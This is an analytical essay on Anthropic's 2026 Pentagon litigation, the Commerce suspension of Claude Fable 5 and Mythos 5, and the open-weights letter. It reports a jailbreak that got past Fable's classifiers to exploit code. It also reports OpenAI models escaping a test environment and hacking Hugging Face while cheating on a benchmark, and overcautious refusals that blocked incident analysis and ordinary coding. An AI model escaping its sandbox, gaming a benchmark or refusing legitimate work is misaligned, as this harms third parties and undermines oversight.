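To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government did not dispute the deterrent effect. Lin relied mostly on the officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memorandum cited the company's public statements as a reason not to trust it.

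The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the contract quietly. This is its best answer, because Amodei had been publicly warning about AI for years and the Pentagon acted only after he turned down the clause. Lin rejected it for two reasons. First, the two restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon gave Anthropic a high-level security clearance and never recorded a supply-chain concern. Second, the government was now saying that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said. If officials had believed that in February, Anthropic's signature would not have reduced the risk, yet Hegseth had offered to drop the matter if the company signed.

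Lin also pointed to the government's interest in Claude Mythos, Anthropic's cybersecurity model. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies before releasing it to anyone outside the company, and later gave government partners access. Around the time of Amodei's April talks with White House officials, news reports said that NASA and the National Security Agency had begun using it and that the White House budget office was preparing rules for other agencies to follow. The government did not explain to the court why it would adopt a model from a supplier it suspected of sabotage.

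The government could have argued that officials might accept a model for finding software flaws, with people checking its results, and still refuse to have one from the same company in a weapons system. Mythos is therefore weak evidence that the Pentagon's fears about combat were insincere. It is much better evidence against Trump's order, which covered every agency and every use. Michael's "very close" email of March 4 hurts the Pentagon's case more, because he was offering to put Claude back into the same military systems two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat".

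At the hearing, Lin asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop a company from criticising the president. The lawyer was reluctant to say yes or no.

On due process, Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work and publicly branded it an adversary. Notice might have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had kept growing, but Lin gave this little weight because her injunction had been in force at the time. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, which held that the Pentagon should have given the company Hesai notice and a chance to respond before labelling it a "Chinese military company".

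Lin's reading of the 2010 law was the part of her judgment that most affected other suppliers. She held that Congress had aimed the law at "covert acts or hacks", and that a company does not become an adversary by arguing openly about a contract. The Pentagon had also skipped several required steps. Hegseth stated that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one, and his six letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. The regulations assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was running the negotiations. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order that contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic.

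Anthropic did not win on every point. Lin rejected its argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and some agencies escaped liability on particular claims because they had taken only temporary steps or none.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had filed a brief for the Pentagon in the Washington case. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepted that judges should review national security decisions but thought Lin had given too little weight to the military's uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". His objection is a good argument for changing suppliers, which Lin had left the Pentagon free to do, but a weaker one for Hegseth's order to contractors or Trump's order to civilian agencies.

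### The D.C. Circuit's rulings

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to suspend the designation under the 2018 law while the case went on. The court refused on April 8 but agreed to hear the case quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active military conflict. The order, published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), came from Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, who would also decide the case.

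The appeals court heard arguments on May 19. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, doubted whether judges could second-guess Hegseth at all. Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". Neither remark depends on Anthropic's motives, and the risk Katsas described comes with any large language model.

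Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion of September 25, and Rao joined it. He held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk covered by the 2018 law. He relied on the restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude. Claude's constitution includes respect for privacy and political freedom, and Anthropic blocks the model from tasks such as making biological weapons. Katsas noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. He added that the recent dispute over a military operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

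Katsas gave almost the opposite answers to Lin's on the constitutional claims. He found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not because it supported AI regulation. He also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice of the decision and the reasons for it, and then a fair chance to contest them. Anthropic (2026) had said in its brief that it received Hegseth's letter on March 4 but the formal determination only on March 19, ten days after it sued. Whether that was prompt enough depends partly on whether the Pentagon had an urgent reason to act first and explain later, as the 2018 law allows. Lin had found no such urgency when she considered the designation under the 2010 law.

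The two judges also described Anthropic's speech differently. Katsas asked whether the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for wanting more regulation, while Lin focused on its public criticism of the Pentagon during the negotiations. Lin's account fits the evidence better, because Michael wrote little about regulation in his memorandum and a good deal about the press. Lin was also reviewing the posts by Trump and Hegseth, which contain the clearest signs of retaliation. Katsas's court, the D.C. Circuit, was reviewing a narrower government action, the exclusion under the 2018 law.

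Henderson dissented. The Clearinghouse's summary says she argued that Anthropic "did fall within" the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. This is probably a mistake, perhaps a missing "not", because at the May hearing she called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and saw no "evidence of maliciousness" in Anthropic's conduct. Those remarks do not settle what she later held. She could have accepted that Anthropic met the definition and dissented over notice or free speech, though that would have been a surprising change of mind.

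### Can a supplier that openly enforces its terms be a "risk"?

Katsas and Lin were partly talking about different restrictions. Lin was mainly concerned with the contractual bans on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, which cannot make Claude stop working, while Katsas was concerned with training, which can make Claude refuse. If an officer asks Claude to help plan a lawful strike and it declines because of how Anthropic trained it, the fact that Anthropic published its principles in advance does not help the officer.

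The wording of the 2018 law permits this argument. Anthropic certainly counts as "any person", it shapes Claude's design, and a refusal denies the user a function. If "manipulate" just means to control or influence, it doesn't matter whether the supplier is open about it. The law requires malice only for introducing unwanted functions.

But Congress put "otherwise manipulate" at the end of a list that includes sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction. Courts often read a general term in light of the specific ones before it, and the specific terms here all suggest someone working against the user. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own statements pointed to a different kind of threat.

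A neutral reading of "manipulate" would also cover a huge number of suppliers. Every major AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, and under its agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI also runs its own safety software alongside its models. By Katsas's reasoning, Hegseth could probably have excluded OpenAI too. The Pentagon could answer that the law permits Hegseth to exclude a risky supplier but doesn't require it, so he may choose the companies he trusts. That leaves trust as the main difference between Anthropic and its rivals, and in his memorandum Michael distrusted Anthropic mainly because of how it had behaved during the dispute.

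CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) made a similar complaint on behalf of technology companies, warning that the ruling leaves contractors unsure what counts as a risk. CCIA, a trade association, had supported Anthropic in court, and its members have an interest in a narrow definition because they sell to the government.

Even if Katsas read the law correctly, the evidence that Claude would refuse military tasks was thin. The refusals Lin examined occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which used the commercial version of Claude, not the Pentagon's Claude Gov. Anthropic said that, outside the contract talks, its government customers had given it only positive feedback about Claude's performance, and the government did not dispute this. Examples of Claude Gov refusing lawful military requests would have made the Pentagon's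 case much stronger.

The Pentagon could also have removed the risk more easily by ending its own use of Claude, which Amodei had already offered to help it do. But its contractors might still have built Claude into the systems they sold to the military, and Katsas treated their use of it as part of the risk. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules appeared to deal with risky subcontractors and that Michael's memorandum had not mentioned the problem. A narrower order about what contractors could put into military systems would have met the concern without calling Anthropic a possible saboteur.

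Anthropic's open insistence on its contract terms does not seem enough to make it a risk under either law. Restrictions trained into the model could be a risk under the 2018 law if they are likely to interfere with the buyer's work. The majority in Washington thought the Pentagon had shown this, but deferred heavily to the secretary's judgment.

### What remains in force

Lin's judgment removes the designation under the 2010 law. She also held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction against both Hegseth's order to contractors and the agencies' enforcement of Trump's ban. She refused the government's request to delay the injunction for a week. Civilian agencies may therefore buy Claude, but none is required to.

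The exclusion under the 2018 law still stands, and Lin cannot overturn it because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority to review it. The exclusion lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the judges had delayed the effect of their September ruling. The delay should make little practical difference, since in April they had already declined to suspend the exclusion.

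Some contractors may go further than the exclusion requires. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely. For a company that depends on Pentagon contracts, switching to another model may be cheaper than proving that it kept Claude out of its military work.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges or, failing that, the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without "any evidence of hostility or bad motive". It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's. Law360's *Anthropic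 Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported its broader warning that American companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

The full court had not acted on the petition when Morse wrote about it on November 20. He thought it would probably agree to rehear the case because the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. The result could also affect the California case, where the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction had been on hold, at both sides' request, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

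## Why did the government take two Claude models offline in June 2026?

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department, which controls American exports, barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that someone would use the models for cyberattacks. Anthropic thought the evidence was trivial, but it complied within hours by switching both models off for everyone.

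### Two versions of one model

Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, on June 9. They share an underlying model and differ only in their safeguards. That model is exceptionally good at finding software vulnerabilities, which are mistakes that can let an attacker in, and at working out how to exploit them. Defenders want the same skill, because they can't repair a flaw they haven't found. Anthropic therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. It put Fable 5 on general sale with much tighter safeguards.

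Fable relied heavily on classifiers, which block requests that seem to ask for help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, as a margin for error. A jailbreak is a technique for getting past such safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable before its release without finding a universal jailbreak, but that it expected someone to find one eventually.

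Some officials were uneasy about Mythos before Fable came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Anthropic had cleared a list of 111 organisations with the government and later told officials it had added about 50 more. The administration suspected one of them, a South Korean telecommunications company, of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. According to the Post, the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release.

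### Amazon's warning

Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest as much as $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. Amazon's researchers found a way past Fable's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Amazon told Anthropic about the finding.

Accounts differ on how the White House learned of the jailbreak. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, it happened almost by accident, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on a June 11 call with White House officials about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every lab's frontier models. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's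 Fable* (2026), Amazon seems more deliberate. It called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies also called. Nolan (2026) noted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that an unnamed source had told Politico that the government asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

Amazon would not discuss the calls. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation, S&P Global (2026) reported. Amazon's warning explains why the government acted that Friday. It is unknown whether Jassy wanted or expected a ban.

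The two sides also disagree about what happened on June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, and would not explain the "national security threat". David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, said Amodei refused the administration's request to fix the jailbreak or withdraw Fable. Both sides say Amodei argued against withdrawal. The order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

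### How an export control reached every user

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a notice to one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Such a letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that a new rule usually requires. Commerce had previously used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Anthropic now needed a licence to send either model abroad or to provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was, according to a Bloomberg report republished by News Times (2026).

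The order's second part made it so broad. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rule exempts permanent residents, but not a French engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The order also barred a French customer in Paris and a French student in Boston from using the models.

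Anthropic did not know which of its users these were. People sign up for a cloud service with an email address, and the R Street Institute, a think tank, pointed out that they don't have to state their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would have missed the student in Boston. Anthropic might have built a system to verify passports and immigration papers, but not in one evening, and Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties for breaking the order.

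Everyone using Fable therefore lost access to it, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. A British member of parliament said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using it. Mythos 5's partners lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. Older models such as Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available, so most customers could switch to a less capable model. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies could face interruptions if they had built Fable into their own software.

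The legal basis for the order was uncertain. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions behind it. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other deals with goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, so it hardly explains why the ban also covered Canadians.

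It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. Fable users send requests and receive answers, but never receive the model's weights. Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered it.

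Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the argument that giving a foreign lab access to Fable amounts to handing over the technology, because the lab could train a copy on Fable's answers through distillation. The essay rejects this argument because the deemed-export rule leaves out software in the form that computers run, even though a determined engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government. He thought the legal framework was at least plausible, since a model's answers might count as controlled technology if they help someone build a cyberweapon. But he doubted that this could justify cutting off every foreign user unless Fable's safeguards were inadequate. One customer, Legion LegalTech, sued on June 23, a week before the government lifted the controls.

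### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Sacks said the jailbreak gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety". Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China or Russia might obtain the models. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but could not establish what evidence they had. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this with the company.

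Anthropic replied in its June 12 statement that the order was a "misunderstanding" and that the jailbreak had revealed only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It disagreed "that the finding of a narrow potential jailbreak should be cause for recalling" a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that such a standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry, since no developer can prevent every jailbreak.

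By the end of June, Anthropic had tested the claim that the finding was minor. Several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that exploited one of them. Anthropic chose and ran these tests, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, had come to a similar view after Anthropic gave her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask.

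These results are good evidence that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that an attacker couldn't already get elsewhere, but they don't rule out a more dangerous version of the same technique. Officials told Axios that they were less worried about other models because those models did not reach Mythos's level. They were therefore judging the capabilities behind Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic was judging what the jailbreak had produced. After one jailbreak had worked, it was reasonable to ask whether the safeguards had other gaps. Answering that required trying to extend the jailbreak, and the government published no evidence in June that anyone had done so. Four House members, two from each party, asked Commerce on June 18 for its technical evaluations and legal authority, according to the Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier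 AI Export Controls* (2026).

Anthropic had also given the government reason to worry by warning for months that Mythos was too dangerous for general release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it. Days before the order, Amodei had written that the government should be able to block models that pose unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated this on June 12, but said such a power needed a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A letter with no technical details, sent a few hours after a 90-minute ultimatum, fell well short of that standard. When the open-weights dispute began in July, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5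 ban*, accused the company of abandoning the case it had made for itself in June.

### What Anthropic changed

Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but Herrera and Nolan reported that talks had stalled by Tuesday. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Reddie (2026) noted that he also exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Fable stayed offline until the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30.

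Fable was therefore unavailable from the night of June 12 until July 1, or about 18 and a half days. Axios's figure of "nearly three weeks" is right. Bove (2026) wrote that Fable came back after two weeks, which is too short for Fable but correct for the organisations that regained access to Mythos on June 26.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Opus 4.8 answers any request the classifier blocks. Anthropic still maintained that the technique had only allowed routine defensive work, and it admitted that the classifier would also block more ordinary coding requests. Users soon complained about this, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, whose founder Andrew Ng sits on Amazon's board.

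Anthropic also agreed to give officials earlier access to powerful future models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and supply computing power for government testing. Lutnick's letter lifting the controls, quoted by 9to5Mac, also recorded a commitment to report "malicious activity." Some of these commitments expanded work that Anthropic had been doing with the government for nearly two years.

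Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Anthropic proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much more it lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. An agreed scale might have shortened the argument on June 12, though officials would still have had to trust Anthropic's scoring or do their own.

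### Who defended Anthropic?

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was still publicly silent on June 18, a day after sitting beside Trump at a G7 meeting that Amodei also attended. Amazon, whose warning had set off the crisis, stayed out of the negotiations.

Security experts were much more supportive. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) counted nearly 150 signatories within days. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that they included executives from Google, Adobe and Zoom. They signed as individuals, and many wanted the models for their own work, but Anthropic still had support from people at a direct competitor. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations supports targeted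 controls on access to AI models, but he called the ban on foreigners inside the United States "just absurd" in *Tech World Reacts to Trump Controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026).

Technology investors were divided or quiet. Techdirt's *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models* complained that Sacks and others who had attacked Biden's much milder AI order now defended a shutdown or said nothing. Financial investors hardly reacted. Oninvest reported that a contract tracking Anthropic's expected share price fell about 4% and then recovered. The contract traded on a cryptocurrency exchange, though, and is a poor guide to what large shareholders thought.

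### Would another lab have been treated the same way?

The best comparison is the government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities, according to a source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI released it to about 20 companies on June 26 and had permission for a wide launch by July 7, though a White House official said no permission was needed. OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

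So the government was prepared to restrict any model at that level, and Anthropic was not the only lab to object. But OpenAI got a request before its launch, after showing officials the model for a month, and nobody lost a product they were already using, whereas Anthropic got an order three days after its launch. Timing explains part of the difference, because officials can ask a company to delay a release only before it happens.

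Anthropic's bad relations with the administration may also have contributed to the order. Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, but Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. The claim in Axios that Anthropic brought the controls on itself matches the government's account. But if the National Security Agency was already asking for controls before Fable's launch, Anthropic's response on June 12 was only part of the cause.

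OpenAI also negotiated knowing what had happened to Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process for releasing new models. OpenAI went along with the government's request, so we can't learn from its case what would have happened if it had refused.

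## Why did Anthropic not sign the open-weights letter?

On July 16, about two weeks after Fable 5 came back online, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights later that month. According to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026), the model scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models. Moonshot said it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. If that was true, customers would soon be able to download for free a model close in quality to the ones those two companies were selling.

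### The threat of a ban

Some officials had wanted to restrict Chinese open-weight models for at least a year. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on July 20 that Kimi K3 had revived their efforts. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting Chinese labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would in effect have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. The White House had considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped these plans, but some of those officials had since left.

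The discussion reached senior officials in July. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises New York Times reporting that White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Bessent and Lutnick debated sanctions, a blacklist, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models.

An expert interviewed in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* said the worry in Washington was about Chinese models, most of which are open, and that nobody there was pushing to outlaw open weights in general. But the best open models were largely Chinese, so a ban on Chinese models would have removed many of the open models that American companies most wanted to use.

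### What the signatories argued

The open-weights letter, published on July 24, compared open-weight models to open-source software, which anyone can read and modify and which now runs much of the internet. It did not mention China or Moonshot.

The letter's signatories argued that open weights let a startup or university build on a model without paying to train one. They said a company can use a small, cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier model only when it needs one. They also said open weights force competition among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications, and let customers keep control of their own data and avoid depending on one supplier.

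The signatories admitted "real and distinct risks", saying that nobody can recall released weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still thought openness might be one of the best routes to safety. Attackers already use advanced AI, they argued, so defenders need equally capable models. Closed models can also fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects many people. Thousands of researchers can look for weaknesses in an open model and develop safeguards.

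The comparison with open-source software is weakest on this last point. When someone finds a flaw in an open-source program, its maintainers publish a fix, and users install it because they want to be safe. If a released model turns out to be good at helping criminals, researchers can publish a safer version, but the criminals will keep the old one.

The signatories asked the government to give startups and researchers more computing power, to invest in shared datasets and tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended ordinary distillation. They did not promise to publish any weights, so a company that sold closed models could sign without changing its business.

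### From 25 signatures to more than 270

The number of signatories doubled to 50 within about a day, according to The State of AI. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX joined over the weekend of July 25 and 26. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gives a count of 235 by August 2, including Amazon, which had not been among the first 25. By August 3 the total was over 270.

Palantir had signed on the first day. Anthropic therefore stood apart from business partners such as Palantir and Amazon, as well as from competitors.

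Many signatories would profit from open models. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, pointed out that wider use of AI means more chip sales for Nvidia. Google and Amazon design some of their own chips, but a company that runs an open model on its own machines has no such alternative, as Tom's Hardware noted, so it is more likely to buy from Nvidia. Cheap models also lower the cost of what cloud companies and software makers sell.

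OpenAI and Google are harder to explain this way, because they too depend on closed models. But OpenAI also offers some open models, and it told the New York Times that both kinds have a role. The Times also reported that OpenAI had joined Anthropic in pressing the government to restrict Chinese rivals. A company could evidently sign the letter and still want restrictions on Moonshot, so we can't infer much from OpenAI's signature about how far its policy differed from Anthropic's.

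### What Amodei accepted and what he rejected

Amodei replied on July 27 in a post for Anthropic, agreeing with much of the letter but objecting to two of its claims. He did not explicitly say why the company had not signed, but the post is the closest Anthropic has come to an explanation.

Amodei began with two dangers. The first, which worried him more, was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people. Open weights have little to do with this danger. He thought the most dangerous model might be one that China trained in secret and gave only to its army and security services.

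The second danger was that someone would use a powerful model for a cyber or biological attack, or that the model would have serious alignment problems and behave in ways its developers did not intend. Here he did think open models could be riskier, because their makers cannot easily restrict, monitor or withdraw them. But he argued that stopping American businesses from using them would not help, since attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed instead to keep advanced chips from China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

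Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control, and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was "at least as likely" in both cases.

The word "necessarily" is Amodei's. The signatories had written only that openness "may be" an important path to safety, so he was arguing against a stronger claim than theirs. But their conclusion depends on something close to the stronger claim. Open models surely do "broaden defensive capability", as the signatories said, but if they helped attackers even more, the benefit to defenders would not be a good enough reason to release them.

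Most of the evidence from 2026 on safeguards favours Amodei. CNAS (2026), a think tank that favours restrictions on Chinese AI, describes tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. In those tests, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models nearly always refused. Developers have also been slow to test for the particular risks of open release. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family followed all four of the evaluation approaches the paper proposed, and most followed none.

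This evidence is about what developers do now, and they could do better. Amodei himself mentioned research by Anthropic and AE Studio on training methods that might make open models safer.

### Do open models help attackers or defenders more?

Amodei used biology to support his doubts about defenders. He worried that a capable enough model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with easily obtained materials. A defender could use the same model to design a vaccine, but would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to hundreds of millions of people. Amodei thought this takes years even when rushed, as it was under Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use. Giving both sides a better model would therefore speed up the attacker's work much more than the defender's.

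This is a good argument if the model removes the attacker's main obstacle. If that obstacle is skilled laboratory work, advice from a model may not be enough. Amodei was describing a risk from future models and gave no measurement of how much current ones help.

The signatories' example was cybersecurity, where defenders are better placed because they can write a fix for a flaw and send it to every user over the internet, without a factory or clinical trial. An incident that July supported their argument. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused for security reasons, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

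The attackers in this case were closed models, which supports the signatories' warning that closed models are not inherently safe. The case also shows that a safeguard meant to stop attackers can stop a victim from investigating an attack. But Hugging Face might not have needed open weights if a closed lab had given security teams special access to a model that would answer, as Anthropic does with Mythos.

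How much an open model would help an attacker depends on how capable it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by British and American government testers the day before the letter, found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone gave it a way in. It did much worse on harder tasks. In 41 tasks based on flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser, it never managed to run code of its own choosing, while the strongest comparison models succeeded on 20 on average. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* added that the simulated network had no defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so a real company might have been harder to attack.

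But open models were catching up. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that the British institute had found that the gap between open and closed models in cybersecurity was shrinking that year (Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*). In September an American frontier lab reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the lab's findings in a joint report with the House's select committee on China, and added that users could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

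Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release only five months before, so defenders with early access had about five months to fix flaws before anyone could download a model of similar ability. I think this head start is the strongest argument for Amodei's side in cybersecurity, even though keeping the model closed did not keep its abilities away from attackers for good. Whether five months was enough depends on how quickly defenders acted, and a small hospital may take much longer than Google to install a fix.

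There is now evidence from real attacks too. In late September and early October, someone breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports cited by the two House committees, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This shows that criminals can use open models successfully, but not whether attackers or defenders gain more overall, because the news rarely covers a bank that fixes a flaw before anyone attacks it.

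Amodei wanted "rigorous pre-release testing" to answer the question. Such tests can measure what a model can do, but not how fast thousands of companies will repair their systems. If anyone will be able to download the model, the tests should cover a version with its safeguards removed. To measure the speed of repairs, researchers would need to give the same model to attackers and defenders on a realistic network and compare the time it takes to build a working attack with the time it takes to install a fix. They would also need to record breaches and repairs after a capable open model comes out, and compare the results with those of defenders who had only restricted access to closed models.

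In biology, researchers could test whether a model helps people carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require the same skills as dangerous ones. The results might well favour open release in cybersecurity and count against it in biology. But a developer has to make one decision for both fields, because the same weights contain the model's knowledge of viruses and software.

### Was Anthropic protecting its business?

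On July 19, before the letter appeared, David Sacks wrote that the closed labs "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". After the weekend's signatures he wrote that "the entire tech industry (save for Anthropic)" had come out for open-source AI, a term he used loosely for open weights. He now counted OpenAI, one of the two labs he had called a duopoly a week earlier, among the supporters just because it had signed.

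Amodei admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this "has never been my goal". He also argued against the ban that would have helped Anthropic most directly, a proposal to stop American businesses from using Chinese models.

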